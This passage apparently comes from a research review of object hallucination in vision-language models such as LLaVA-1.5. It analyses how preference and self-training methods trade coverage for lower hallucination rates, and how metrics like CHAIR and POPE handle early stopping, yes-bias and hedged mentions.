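Length-matched tests such as the one by Wei and colleagues therefore fail to detect when a model fills its descriptions with repetition or atmosphere. A shared limit on length has the same weakness. Sandhu and colleagues, who adjusted LLaVA's attention instead of training it on preferences, limited both the original and the adjusted model to 64 tokens. The share of captions with an invented object still fell from 28.0 to 21.5 percent, and they concluded that generating less text could not explain the whole reduction. But they acknowledge that the adjusted model wrote only 28 words within that limit, while the original wrote 50, so the test did not equalise length or coverage.

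### Making the trained models write more

If the trained models leave out objects because they stop too soon, making them continue should restore those objects. Lee tested this by applying a negative bias of up to 10 to the EOS logit, which makes a model less likely to stop, and limiting descriptions to 512 tokens. The table shows the most coverage each model regained while fewer than 5 percent of its descriptions reached the limit.

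| Model | Coverage lost on COCO | Share regained, COCO | Share regained, AMBER | Added mentions that name a new category, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 12.3 points | 2% | 17% | 6 of 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 15.2 points | 9% | 24% | 38 of 989 |
| CSR | 14.7 points | 4% | 8% | 19 of 529 |
| HA-DPO | 4.5 points | 58% | 76% | 101 of 1,224 |

The first three models mostly repeated themselves. CHAIR-DPO's descriptions grew from 78 to 117 words, but the average number of kinds of objects rose only from 2.06 to 2.13. In one of Lee's examples, RLAIF-V had already described a bride, a groom and their cake. When it was made to continue, it added a sentence about the lovely moment the couple were sharing over the cake.

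On COCO, the base model named 47 or 48 percent of the object categories that each of these three models missed when describing the same photograph. On AMBER, it named 15 to 18 percent.

The test is weaker for RLAIF-V than for the others, because even the strongest bias lengthened its descriptions by only about five words. The test also makes a model continue past the point where it would have stopped, when a general closing remark comes naturally. Asking for more detail, or sampling instead of taking the most probable token, might bring back more objects, but Lee tried neither on the trained models.

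Even so, the result shows that the trained models don't lose objects by stopping early. They leave objects out along the way and keep writing, although early stopping reproduces much of their scores. Lee therefore calls the stopping share a reproduction ratio and makes no causal claim. For CHAIR-DPO, stopping the base model early, a much simpler change, reproduces 77 percent of the drop in CHAIRi, so nobody can distinguish that part of the drop from the effect of early stopping using CHAIRi alone. This doesn't mean that a learned habit of stopping caused 77 percent of the improvement.

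### Recognition and the readiness to say yes

Yes/no questions about objects allow a similar comparison. POPE contains 9,000 such questions about COCO photographs, and the correct answer to half of the questions is "yes". The absent objects were chosen at random in one part, by how common they are in another, and by how often they appear with objects in the photograph in the third. A model that has become more cautious will answer "yes" less often, which alone can change its accuracy.

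Lee shifted the base model's preference between "yes" and "no" by a constant until it answered "yes" as often as each trained model. The shifted base model and each trained model then differed in accuracy by less than 0.8 points on every part of POPE, and they gave the same answer to 94 to 99 percent of the questions. RLAIF-V changed the most, with its share of "yes" answers on the random part falling from 40.6 to 33.5 percent and its accuracy from 88.4 to 82.8 percent. CSR hardly changed, so whatever made it leave objects out of its descriptions did not make it deny them when asked.

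This also helps explain why two papers disagree about HA-DPO. Zhao and colleagues reported that it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the random part from 89.6 to 90.5 percent, whereas in Lee's test it lowered accuracy from 88.4 to 86.6 percent. The share of "yes" answers fell in both tests. It started at 51.1 percent in Zhao and colleagues' test, slightly above the correct 50 percent, but at 40.6 percent in Lee's, where the fall moved it further from the correct share. Zhao and colleagues' figures also imply that, after training, the model confirmed 87.7 percent of the objects that were present, down from 90.7. The different starting points may come from differences in the prompt, but neither paper establishes this.

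Another of Lee's tests is more favourable to RLAIF-V. Lee took the base model's descriptions of the 500 photographs and measured how much probability each trained model gave to every object word in them, compared with the base model. On average, RLAIF-V lowered the probability of correct objects by a factor of about 15 and of wrong objects by a factor of about 1,000, a ratio of about 67. When Lee replaced the photograph with an unrelated one, that ratio dropped to about 2, so most of the selectivity came from the image.

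The other three models penalized wrong objects at most 1.7 times as much as correct ones, and substituting an unrelated photograph did not reduce this ratio. They may have learned which object words tend to be wrong in general, such as "chair" in a description of any room, without using the picture. An obvious weakness of the test is that it scores the trained models on text that another model wrote. CHAIR-DPO's and CSR's own descriptions changed a great deal, which the small changes measured in this test can hardly explain.

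RLAIF-V used the image to choose between object words, yet on POPE it was no better than a base model that says "no" more often. Training may have taught it to use, while describing, what the base model could already tell when asked. Indirect evidence is consistent with this explanation. Han and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B was usually right when it denied the existence of an object it had just described, and RLAIF-V's training method relies on a judge that answers a yes/no question about every claim. If so, the model describes images more accurately without recognising any more in them, which is a third possibility besides better recognition and saying less.

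### How far the results extend

The study concerns only LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, with greedy decoding and one prompt, "Please describe this image in detail." Both COCO sets come from the same collection, so the second helps check whether the results were due to chance, but not how the models would do on other kinds of photograph. The scores cover only objects, not attributes or relations. Lee also didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, so a few of the intervals that narrowly exclude zero may do so by chance.

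No other group appears to have repeated the comparison or published a reply. The loss of coverage is better established than the shares. Compagnoni and colleagues had already reported a Cover of 46.6 percent for CHAIR-DPO at the lowest $\beta$, the same figure that Lee obtained. Fazli and colleagues' results for altered decoding are consistent with this loss, but they don't include preference training. A replication on a newer model would take little compute, since the curve takes a single pass, but it would need a trained model whose base is also public.

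### Adding the lost objects back

The base model's description often includes objects that the trained model left out, so Lee tried combining the two descriptions. For each object category that only the base model named, the procedure looks up the log-probability the base model assigned to the word when generating it. If this is above a threshold, the procedure adds a sentence to the trained model's description, such as "There is also a handbag in the image." The procedure needs no further training and does not check the object against the photograph.

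Lee used the first COCO set to choose a threshold for each trained model that would return its coverage to the base model's level, then applied the same thresholds to the second set. On the second set, the base model had 80.1 percent coverage and a distinct-object hallucination rate of 26.9 percent. The table shows each trained model's results before and after restoring coverage.

| Model | Coverage | Distinct-object rate | Points below the base model's rate | Added objects that were correct |
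|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% → 79.2% | 8.4% → 21.6% | 5.24 [3.92, 6.60] | 44.8% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% → 79.5% | 7.6% → 25.0% | 1.85 [0.98, 2.77] | 41.4% |
| CSR | 64.7% → 79.7% | 12.2% → 25.8% | 1.08 [0.15, 2.05] | 44.6% |
| HA-DPO | 76.3% → 79.5% | 20.9% → 23.9% | 2.94 [1.46, 4.47] | 40.0% |

All four models came within a point of the base model's coverage and kept a lower hallucination rate, so Lee's procedure worked as intended. But most of the improvement from training disappeared, and more than half of the added sentences were false. Before restoration, 15.2 percent of CHAIR-DPO's descriptions contained an invented object. Afterward, 52.4 percent did, close to the base model's 55.2 percent.

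F1 still rose, by 1.8 points for RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V's F1 before restoration was about 77 percent, so adding an object would raise the expected score if its chance of being correct was more than half that, or about 38.5 percent. The added objects were correct 44.8 percent of the time, which was enough to raise F1 even though most of them were wrong. Appending every object that only the base model had named, without any threshold, would have left RLAIF-V's F1 almost unchanged, because 38.5 percent of those objects were correct. Neither result would be much of an improvement for a reader who has to rely on each sentence.

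The base model's confidence helps somewhat in choosing which candidates to add. Lee found that a correct candidate from the first set had a higher log-probability than a wrong one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. On the second set, adding candidates at random gave similar coverage but a hallucination rate 1.6 to 3.8 points higher. The stopping curve is a harder baseline to beat than random choice. At nearly full coverage, restored RLAIF-V was 3.1 points better than the base model stopped at the same coverage, while CHAIR-DPO and CSR were no better. With a stricter threshold, meant to bring coverage halfway between that of the trained and base models, RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO were better than the curve by 5.4 and 4.4 points. CSR's lead of 1.9 points was within the margin of error.

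Most of the objects that the base model named but RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO or CSR left out were not in the photograph. Only 38.5 to 41.8 percent of them were, compared with 73.1 percent of all the objects the base model named. Dropping the same number of objects at random would have removed far more correct ones.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because stopping early also removes mostly wrong objects. Lee's figures for the second set imply that stopping the base model at 70.4 percent coverage removes about 150 correct categories and 240 wrong ones, so about 38 percent of what it removes is correct. The trained models lost more coverage than that, so the comparison is inexact, but a model can drop mostly wrong objects without getting better at recognizing them.

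The base model's confidence also doesn't reliably separate the remaining correct objects from objects it hallucinates. For the photograph in which RLAIF-V failed to name a truck, the base model's log-probabilities were −0.83 for the truck, −1.18 for a car, −1.23 for a fire hydrant and −1.36 for a traffic light. With the threshold at −1.29, the procedure restored the truck but also added the car and the hydrant, neither of which was there. A threshold of −1 would have restored only the truck, but it would leave out more of the real objects in other photographs. Lee concludes that such candidates need verification, which would mean checking each one against the image.

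## What changes over successive rounds of self-training

Lee's comparisons use one finished model per method, so they can't show when during training the descriptions lost invented objects or correct ones. Self-alignment usually runs for several rounds, with smaller gains each time. The first round may mostly remove errors, while later rounds mostly remove detail. If so, a developer who kept training until the hallucination rate stopped falling would end up with a model that describes less without being more accurate.

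### CSR over five rounds

Zhou and colleagues report hallucination rates on 500 COCO photographs after every round of CSR. Their main results are for three rounds, and they write in their limitations that they lacked the computing power for more, but their appendix has scores for five. The table shows these scores for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

| Rounds | 7B: CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Length | 13B: CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Length |
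|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 14.9 | 89.0 | 48.3 | 14.1 | 89.7 |
| 1 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 80.6 | 36.0 | 9.0 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 6.1 | 82.6 | 36.0 | 7.8 | 105.0 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 83.3 | 28.0 | 7.3 | 107.8 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 5.9 | 81.3 | 27.4 | 7.4 | 112.3 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 82.1 | 28.0 | 7.3 | 102.4 |

For the 7B model, CHAIRs fell by 27.8 points over three rounds, 22.2 of them in the first. CHAIRi fell by 8.9 points, 7.7 of them in the first round. Each later round changed CHAIRs by less than four points. With 500 photographs, two models can differ by about five points by chance, or somewhat less if both describe the same photographs, so no single later round clearly helped. But together the later rounds did help, since CHAIRs fell another 8.3 points from the end of round one to the end of round five.

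The 13B model improved less steadily. Its second round left CHAIRs unchanged, its third lowered it by eight points, and the last two made almost no difference. CSR lowered the scores much less on Vila 7B, another open model. CHAIRs went from 31.0 to 29.2, 28.2 and 28.0 percent over three rounds, while CHAIRi fell from 8.8 to 7.9 in the first round and then rose to 8.2.

Description lengths give little evidence that later rounds remove detail. The 7B model's descriptions became about 10 percent shorter in the first round and then stayed the same length, while the 13B model's grew longer for four rounds. But descriptions can stay long and still name fewer objects, and Zhou and colleagues don't report coverage or the number of objects named after any round.

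The two CHAIR rates do contain a hint about the number of objects, because dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{CHAIR}_s}{\text{CHAIR}_i}=\frac{\text{object mentions per description}}{\text{wrong mentions per faulty description}}$$

if CHAIRi pools all descriptions. For the 7B model, this ratio fell from 3.8 after round two to 3.2 after round four. For the 13B model, it fell from 4.6 to 3.7. Either the descriptions mentioned objects less often, by as much as 15 to 20 percent, or each faulty description contained more errors. The published figures can't separate the two. The ratio is also noisy, and it rose again slightly in round five for both models, so it is only weak evidence that the later rounds removed detail.

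### Progress on other tests

If later rounds improved recognition, scores on other vision tests should also rise. Zhou and colleagues measure progress by averaging 12 benchmark scores, two of which are CHAIRs and CHAIRi subtracted from 100. The 7B model's average rose from 66.6 to 71.0 in the first round, to 72.1 by the third and to 72.4 by the fifth. The two CHAIR scores account for a little over half of the rise up to round three and about nine tenths of the rise after it, so the other ten scores had almost stopped improving on average while the two CHAIR scores kept improving.

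Accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions follows the same pattern. The 7B model's accuracy rose by 1.0 point in the first round and by only 0.2 points over the next four. The 13B model gained 1.4 points and then lost 0.1. The later rounds apparently did little to improve the models' ability to tell whether an object is in a photograph.

One would expect these results if the later rounds mainly made the models leave more out. The results also fit the more favourable explanation suggested for RLAIF-V, that training taught the model to use what it could already recognise, since a yes/no test would not detect that improvement.

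Zhou and colleagues also print the 13B model's descriptions of two photographs after each round. One is the zoo photograph that the untrained model described as a street scene. Its description changed most after the first round, which placed the family at a petting zoo with "a large, furry brown animal, possibly a yak" and removed the umbrellas, clock and handbag but kept a bench. The second round removed the bench. After the third, the description mentioned one child instead of two, but added the woman's blue shirt and shorts.

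The other photograph shows an old red bus full of passengers. The untrained model's description included two cars and a handbag. After one round of training, the description included three cars but no handbag, and after two rounds it included no cars but quoted the words "Polperro Tram Co." from the bus. After three rounds it included cars again, but it also called the bus a truck. The amount of detail did not fall steadily. Zhou and colleagues selected both cases, so they illustrate what can happen from round to round but are little evidence of what is typical.

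### RLAIF-V and new instructions in each round

CSR reuses its images and prompts, whereas Yu and colleagues select new instructions for every round of RLAIF-V. Over four rounds, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained an invented object fell by 80.7 percent on Object HalBench, and the share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 27.8 to 5.2 percent. For OmniLMM, which judged its own claims, the share of wrong mentions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent.

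The reductions were much smaller, about a third, when human annotators looked for false statements of any kind. On a set of 146 responses, a mix of descriptions and short answers, they found errors in 67.1 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses before training and 44.5 percent after. For OmniLMM, the share fell from 52.7 to 35.6 percent.

To test whether rounds help, Yu and colleagues trained OmniLMM in two ways. When they collected all the preference pairs in advance and ran ordinary DPO on them, the model soon stopped improving. When they instead collected new pairs from the latest model in each round, it kept hallucinating less on Object HalBench and winning more comparisons with GPT-4V on RefoMB, a benchmark of varied questions about images.

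The RefoMB result is some evidence that later rounds do more than remove detail. GPT-4 judges each comparison using a written description of the image that averages about 700 words, and it considers helpfulness as well as the number of false statements, so a model that merely said less would probably not keep winning more often. But the published results come from a development set of only 99 instructions, and only some of these ask for a description. On others, such as a question about the relationship between two people, a correct, direct answer can win without naming many objects.

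Coverage would have been a better check. Yu and colleagues could have measured it with AMBER, but they ran only that benchmark's yes/no questions, so they have no Cover score. Their main results therefore don't show whether the model mentioned fewer correct objects after four rounds of training, or in which round any loss occurred. Lee's coverage figure is for the finished 7B model, so it doesn't show the round either.

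### SVP and recall that measures something else

Giving the model outside information about where objects are could make later rounds more useful. *Feedback-Driven Vision-Language Alignment with Minimal Human Supervision* (Giannone, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SVP. The model first describes a photograph. A separate detector, GroundingDINO, then searches the photograph for the objects described and draws a box around each one it finds. The model receives the object names and box positions as text, with an instruction to check them and look for further objects, and writes a new description.

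SVP scores each new description by how much more probable the boxes made it:

$$S(z)\;\propto\;\log q(z\mid c,g)-\log p_\theta(z\mid c)$$

Here $z$ is the description, $c$ is the image with its instruction and $g$ is the information from the detector. The model is $p_\theta$ without that information and $q$ with it. A high score means the model would have been unlikely to write this description without the boxes. Giannone and colleagues sampled 20 descriptions for each of 1,000 images, kept the highest-scoring ones and trained the model to write them without seeing the boxes. Unlike self-alignment, SVP learns partly from a detector and uses no dispreferred responses.

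In runs of up to three rounds on LLaVA-1.6-7B, SVP clearly improved captioning and hallucination scores in the first two rounds, and then the scores levelled off. So gains can shrink after two rounds even when the training objective is different and a detector supplies information the model lacks.

Giannone and colleagues also report that three rounds raised "object recall" from 79 to over 87 percent. This figure appears to measure yes/no answers rather than the objects named in a description, because the starting value matches the model's recall on POPE, the share of present objects that it confirms when asked. A model can raise its POPE recall by answering "yes" more readily, so the increase may not show that training can reduce hallucination and increase coverage together.

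That seems to explain part of the gain. After one round, recall rose from 79.6 to 84.2 percent and F1 from 86.7 to 88.3. Since half the questions in POPE are about absent objects, these figures imply that the model wrongly confirmed about 4 percent of absent objects before training and 6.5 percent afterwards. Overall accuracy still improved by about one point, so the model became slightly better at telling present objects from absent ones, but it also became noticeably more likely to say that an object was present.

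The paper's evidence on descriptions suggests the opposite. Giannone and colleagues counted groundable objects, which are those the detector can locate, in descriptions written with and without the boxes, and found fewer with SVP. In one place they interpret this as fewer hallucinated objects, but an object that a detector can locate is probably present, so a lower count could also mean that the descriptions covered less. Testing these interpretations would require comparing the descriptions with annotations of what is in the photographs.

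### Comparing one round with the next

Lee's method of stopping a model early could show what each round contributes. Let $H_t$ and $R_t$ be the hallucination rate and coverage after round $t$. $S_{t-1}(R_t)$ is the rate that the previous round's model reaches when it stops early enough to have the new model's coverage. The raw gain and the gain at equal coverage are then

$$g_t=H_{t-1}-H_t,\qquad \Delta_t=S_{t-1}(R_t)-H_t$$

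If the suspicion about later rounds is right, the hallucination rate should still be falling, coverage should be falling at least as fast, and little of the gain should remain at equal coverage. The following invented numbers illustrate this pattern.

| Hypothetical round | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Previous model stopped at the new coverage | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% → 8% | 80% → 77% | 12% | 4 of 6 points |
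| 3 | 6% → 5% | 70% → 67% | 5.1% | 0.1 of 1 point |

Rounds 1 and 3 each lower coverage by three points. In round 1, ending the earlier model's descriptions at 77 percent coverage would lower its hallucination rate from 14 to 12 percent. Training lowers the rate by four points more, so two thirds of the improvement does not come from shorter descriptions. In round 3, ending the earlier model's descriptions sooner would achieve nine tenths of the improvement. A developer who looked only at the hallucination rate would see a small but genuine-looking improvement in round 3.

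None of the results above include the coverage figures needed for this calculation. CSR's published scores match only the first prediction, since the hallucination rate kept falling after round one.

Lee measured CSR once, apparently after the second round. By then, the 7B model had lost 14.5 points of coverage on the first set of COCO photographs, and early stopping reproduced 86 percent of its gain in CHAIRi. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first round produced 7.7 of the 8.8 points gained by that stage. Much of the loss must therefore have happened in the first round, unless the second removed many correct objects for little improvement. This suggests that CSR's loss of detail may begin in the round with the largest gain rather than in later rounds.

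A proper test would need many more photographs as well as the missing checkpoints. Lee's interval for CSR's gain at equal coverage was almost three points wide with 500 photographs, whereas CSR's third round changed the 7B model's CHAIRi by only 0.1 points. Intervals narrow with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the width to 0.4 points would take about 50 times as many photographs, though fewer if consecutive models produce very similar descriptions. Comparing the first round with the fifth, which differ by 1.8 points, would be more practical.

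The choice of hallucination rate also matters more here than in a comparison with the base model. A model from a later round may already spend the end of its descriptions repeating objects. Stopping it early removes correct repeated mentions, which can raise CHAIRi without any new errors. The distinct-object rate avoids this problem. Including the base model's stopping curve would also help, because it shows whether the rounds together have achieved anything that early stopping could not. The previous model's curve shows only what one more round adds.

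### Other reasons for shrinking gains

Later rounds may also achieve less for reasons other than lost detail. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the smaller improvements that the model is converging. The improvements shrink partly because a model that invents fewer objects has fewer left to remove. But they also shrank as a percentage of the score before each round. The first round of CSR cut the 7B model's CHAIRs by 45 percent, and the later rounds cut it by 14, 9, 10 and 4 percent. If every round had cut it by 45 percent, CHAIRs would have been about 8 percent after three rounds instead of 21.

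The responses in each training pair also became more alike. The average reward of the 7B model's preferred responses exceeded that of its dispreferred ones by 0.033 in round one and 0.025 in round two. When two responses are similar, the choice between them may depend less on invented objects and more on small differences in wording. Zhou and colleagues, however, argue that harder pairs strengthen learning. The reward gap stayed at 0.025 to 0.027 from round two onwards while the average benchmark score rose ever more slowly, so the size of the gap can't fully explain the slowdown.

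Reusing the same photographs could have a similar effect. By round three, CSR's model had already trained twice on descriptions of each image and may have had little left to learn from the images. RLAIF-V kept improving with new instructions, which is consistent with this, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Running CSR twice from the same starting point, once with the old photographs and once with new ones, would isolate the effect.

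A judge that shares the model's blind spots would also limit progress, because the errors it accepts can survive every round. Yu and colleagues found that stronger judges led to much larger improvements. When LLaVA-1.5-7B learned from its own judgments of single claims, the share of its descriptions with an invented object fell from about 54 to 39.5 percent. The share fell to 33.0 percent with OmniLMM as the judge instead, and to 20.6 percent with LLaVA-NeXT.

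A judge's blind spots could cause the loss of detail, so the two explanations are compatible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 claims about a set of photographs, 20 of them false. The judge rejects 14 of the false claims and mistakenly rejects 4 of the true ones, so 14 of its 18 rejections are right. Training then removes 13 of the 14 false claims that the judge rejected. The judge rejects only 1 of the 7 false claims that remain, and it still rejects the same 4 true claims, so only 1 of its 5 rejections is right. Under a score that counts rejected claims, as RLAIF-V's does, most of the reward still available comes from leaving out things that are in the image.

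In this example, the judge is no worse than before, but its feedback has become less useful because the model has already learned most of what it can from that judge. A developer could detect this by having people check a sample of rejected claims in every round, and could stop training or switch judges once most of those claims turned out to be true.

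## Stating, hedging or leaving out an uncertain object

A model that is unsure about an object can state it, hedge it or leave it out. Suppose a photograph shows a dark shape under a kitchen table that is probably a dog but might be a cat or a bag.

| Option | Wording | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "A dog lies under the table." | If the shape is a cat or a bag |
| Hedge | "There is possibly a dog under the table." | Arguably never, though it misleads if there is no dog |
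| Vaguer word | "An animal lies under the table." | If the shape is a bag |
| Omission | (nothing about the shape) | Never |

A hedge helps only if it applies to whether the object is there. When LLaVA-1.5-7B described the surfer, it wrote that the cars on the shore were "likely belonging to beachgoers". Here "likely" applies to who owns the cars, so the sentence still asserts that there are cars. A description can also assert that an object is there but hedge what it is. After one round of CSR, the 13B model wrote of "a large, furry brown animal, possibly a yak".

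### When an object is worth naming

Let $p$ be the probability that the object is in the image. Naming it brings a benefit $b$ if it is there and a cost $c$ if it isn't, and leaving it out counts as zero. The expected value of naming it is $pb-(1-p)c$, which is positive when

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If naming a false object does as much harm as naming a true one does good, the model should name any object that is more likely than not to be there. The threshold rises to 80 percent if the harm is four times the benefit, and falls to 20 percent if the harm is a quarter of the benefit. The benefit of naming a true object, $b$, includes avoiding any harm that leaving it out would do.

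*HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang et al., 2023) gives an example where the threshold for mentioning an uncertain object should be low. Only a cat's paw is visible, reaching under a closed door. If the description mentions a cat, a robot can avoid pushing the door, and a mistaken mention would only delay the robot.

Hedging adds a second threshold. Suppose $b=c=1$, and a hedged mention earns 0.6 if the object is there and costs 0.2 if it isn't. The expected values are then

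$$\text{assert: } 2p-1,\qquad \text{hedge: } 0.6p-0.2(1-p)=0.8p-0.2,\qquad \text{omit: } 0$$

Leaving the object out is best when $p$ is below 0.25, hedging is best when $p$ is between 0.25 and two thirds, and stating it is best when $p$ is above two thirds.

More generally, if a hedge earns $h$ and costs $k$, it is the best choice when

$$\frac{k}{h+k}<p<\frac{c-k}{(b-h)+(c-k)}$$

This range exists only if $k/h$ is smaller than $c/b$, so a hedge is useful when it reduces the cost of an error by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit of being right. If readers ignored the word "possibly", hedging would never be better than both stating the object and leaving it out.

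A vaguer word is more likely to be true but gives the reader less information. Suppose the shape under the table has a 60 percent chance of being a dog and a 95 percent chance of being some animal. Saying it is a dog scores 0.2 on average, and hedging scores 0.28. If "animal" scores 0.4 when true and loses 1 when false, it averages 0.33 and is the best choice. If "animal" scores only 0.2 when true, because the reader needs to know which animal it is, its average drops to 0.14 and hedging is best.

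The objects that preference training removes tend to fall in the range where hedging helps, since only about 40 percent of them were correct in Lee's tests. With the values above, stating an average object from this group is worth about −0.2 and hedging it about 0.1. Lee's restoration method added such objects as plain statements, but for readers with these preferences, "There may also be a handbag" would be better than stating the handbag or leaving it out.

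All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If objects given an 80 percent probability are present only 60 percent of the time, the model will state objects that it should hedge.

### How scoring treats a hedge

Metrics that match nouns ignore hedges, so CHAIR counts "possibly a dog" as a dog. A hedge therefore scores the same as an assertion, and hedging is no longer the best choice at any level of confidence. A model trained against this metric has no reason to hedge when it is unsure about a dog, but it does have a reason to leave the dog out. It could also write "an animal". COCO has no category for animals in general, so the metric should count neither an error nor a correct object, as if the model had omitted the dog.

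Human annotators can instead be told not to count hedging as an error. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions and answers in four languages and asked annotators to mark the hallucinated words. The guidelines told them not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", because these are desirable. That is reasonable when a model is uncertain, but if a score counts only marked errors, a model could avoid every penalty by hedging everything, even objects that are clearly visible.

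The same guidelines count a claim as a hallucination if it can't be verified from the image. Calling a blurred dog a husky would therefore be an error even if it is one, while "dog" would be acceptable. This rule favours vaguer words where the image doesn't support precise ones.

The claim counting in RLAIF-V might treat a hedge in either way. The prompt with which Yu and colleagues split responses into claims includes the instruction "Exclude opinions or subjective statements." It doesn't mention uncertainty, so there are at least three things that could happen to "There is possibly a dog under the table":

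- The model treats the sentence as an opinion and drops it, so the judge never checks the dog.
- It rewrites the sentence as "There is a dog under the table", and the judge treats the hedge as an assertion.
- It keeps the word "possibly", and the judge has to answer whether there is possibly a dog under the table. A judge could say yes to this even when it thinks a dog is unlikely.

In the third case, the hedge would probably remain after the next step too, because the prompt that turns claims into questions forbids adding content. The outcome depends on the model that does the splitting, a version of Llama 3 8B that Yu and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples from a larger model.

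If the count does exclude hedged claims, some of the resulting preference pairs would be useful, because a description with "possibly a dog" would beat one that asserts a dog the judge rejects. But a model could learn to hedge even about clearly visible dogs, since the judge might wrongly reject any plain statement. The score also would not favour hedging over leaving the dog out.

### Hedging in model descriptions

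The most direct evidence on hedging comes from Hsu, Kirtane and Huang's *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026). They had five models describe COCO photographs, then had GPT-4o judge from the text alone whether each mention of an object was a claim that the object was present. They call the other mentions "non-assertive". These include hedges, negations ("no cars are visible"), purposes ("a bench for people to sit on") and depictions ("a painting of a ship"). They used COCO's annotations to determine which objects were actually present.

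Non-assertive mentions made up only 1.3 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's object mentions and 5.0 percent of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model. In the benchmark, hedges were about a third of LLaVA's non-assertive mentions and half of Qwen's. If ordinary captions have the same mix, LLaVA hedges about one object mention in 200 and Qwen about one in 40.

CHAIR counted 49 to 59 percent of the hedged mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model. Because CHAIR checks only for the object, whether or not the mention is hedged, this also roughly estimates how often the hedged objects were absent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the estimate was 52 percent for hedged objects and 6.6 percent for objects it stated plainly. The two figures come from slightly different lists of true objects, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Qwen's hedges evidently mark its less reliable objects, and those objects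 are present about half the time, which is within the range where hedging was best in the example above.

The figures also suggest that noun matching noticeably penalises newer models for hedges and other non-assertive mentions. CHAIR flagged 49 percent of Qwen's non-assertive mentions and 68 percent of its real hallucinations. Given how common each kind is, this implies that more than a third of these flags fell on objects Qwen never claimed were there. The share was only about 2 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which hallucinates far more and hedges less. Hsu and colleagues warn that a developer could therefore improve a model's score by making it hedge or negate less, without changing how often it hallucinates.

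Using a language model as a judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hsu and colleagues also tested THRONE, a metric in which a language model decides whether a caption implies that an object exists. It wrongly flagged at most 14 percent of negations but flagged 55 to 62 percent of hedged mentions, so it apparently treated "possibly a dog" as implying a dog. Hedges are also hard for people to classify. Two annotators who checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels agreed with 98.9 percent of its negation labels and 82.6 percent of its hedging labels.

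Automatic hallucination detectors, most of which use a model's internal signals to find wrong objects, had similar trouble. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Hsu and colleagues largely corrected the detectors by adding about 100 non-assertive examples to the detectors' training data. On the four newer models, a similar correction took five to ten times as many examples, and the detectors then caught fewer real hallucinations. Hedges remained the hardest kind of non-assertive example. A developer who used such a detector as a reward could end up training a model not to hedge.

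Evidence from text-only models gives less reason to trust hedges. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the words language models use to express confidence don't reliably indicate how often the models are right. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls it well established that models struggle to express their uncertainty as people would. These findings are compatible with Qwen's results, because hedges can mark objects that are more likely to be wrong on average even if "possibly" and "probably" don't correspond to stable probabilities.

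*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) aims to match a vision-language model's stated confidence to its accuracy on questions about single objects. It calls the problem unsolved, partly because objects may be blurred or hidden and learned language patterns can override weak visual evidence. Its method improved the match between stated and internal confidence, but answering a question about one object is easier than deciding what to hedge in a full description.

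There is little evidence on hedging in trained models. Hsu and colleagues compare different models rather than the same model before and after preference training, so their results don't show whether self-feedback makes a model hedge more or less.

### Marking doubtful objects with brackets

Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA to put square brackets around objects it might be guessing. They ran a separate image-tagging model, RAM, on the photographs in LLaVA's existing training data, then bracketed the annotated objects in the captions that RAM failed to detect. The bracketed objects were therefore mostly real but hard to see, and LLaVA had to learn from them which objects it could not make out itself.

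They tested the result on 100 photographs, using GPT-4 to extract the objects and compare them with the annotations. In the 7B model's descriptions, 63.9 percent of bracketed objects were wrong, compared with 17.1 percent of the others. For the 13B model, the figures were 62.3 and 11.6 percent.

Zhai and colleagues report that marking lowered the 7B model's CHAIRi from 25.3 to 14.0 percent. But their scoring rule for this comparison doesn't count a wrong object in brackets as an error, though it still includes the object in the total. Counting every wrong object gives about 25.5 percent for the 7B model, essentially the same as before, and about 19.3 percent for the 13B model, up from 16.0. The models bracketed nearly half of their wrong objects.

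The brackets could still be useful to a reader. The 7B model's figures imply that each description has about 6.9 right objects, with 0.6 of these objects in brackets, and 2.4 wrong objects, with 1.1 in brackets. The table compares three ways of handling the doubtful objects, using the earlier values and treating brackets as hedges.

| Bracketed objects | Value per description |
|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 4.6 |
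| Left out | 5.0 |
| Hedged | 5.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from no longer stating the doubtful objects as fact. Mentioning them with a hedge instead of leaving them out adds a little more, but would add nothing if the penalty for a wrong hedge were about 0.34 instead of 0.2. It is also unclear how much the bracketed objects contribute to coverage, since including them raised the 13B model's coverage by 4.6 points but the 7B model's by only 0.02.

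A second method in the same paper lets the user choose how much the model guesses. It adds one trained layer, with a control value $\varepsilon$ between −1 and 1:

$$M'(x)=H\big(B(x)+\varepsilon\,W B(x)\big)$$

$B(x)$ is the model's internal representation of the next word, $H$ converts it into logits, and $W$ is the matrix that training adjusts. Zhai and colleagues trained $W$ with $\varepsilon=-1$ on captions that mention only objects RAM could detect, and with $\varepsilon=1$ on captions that include objects it could not detect.

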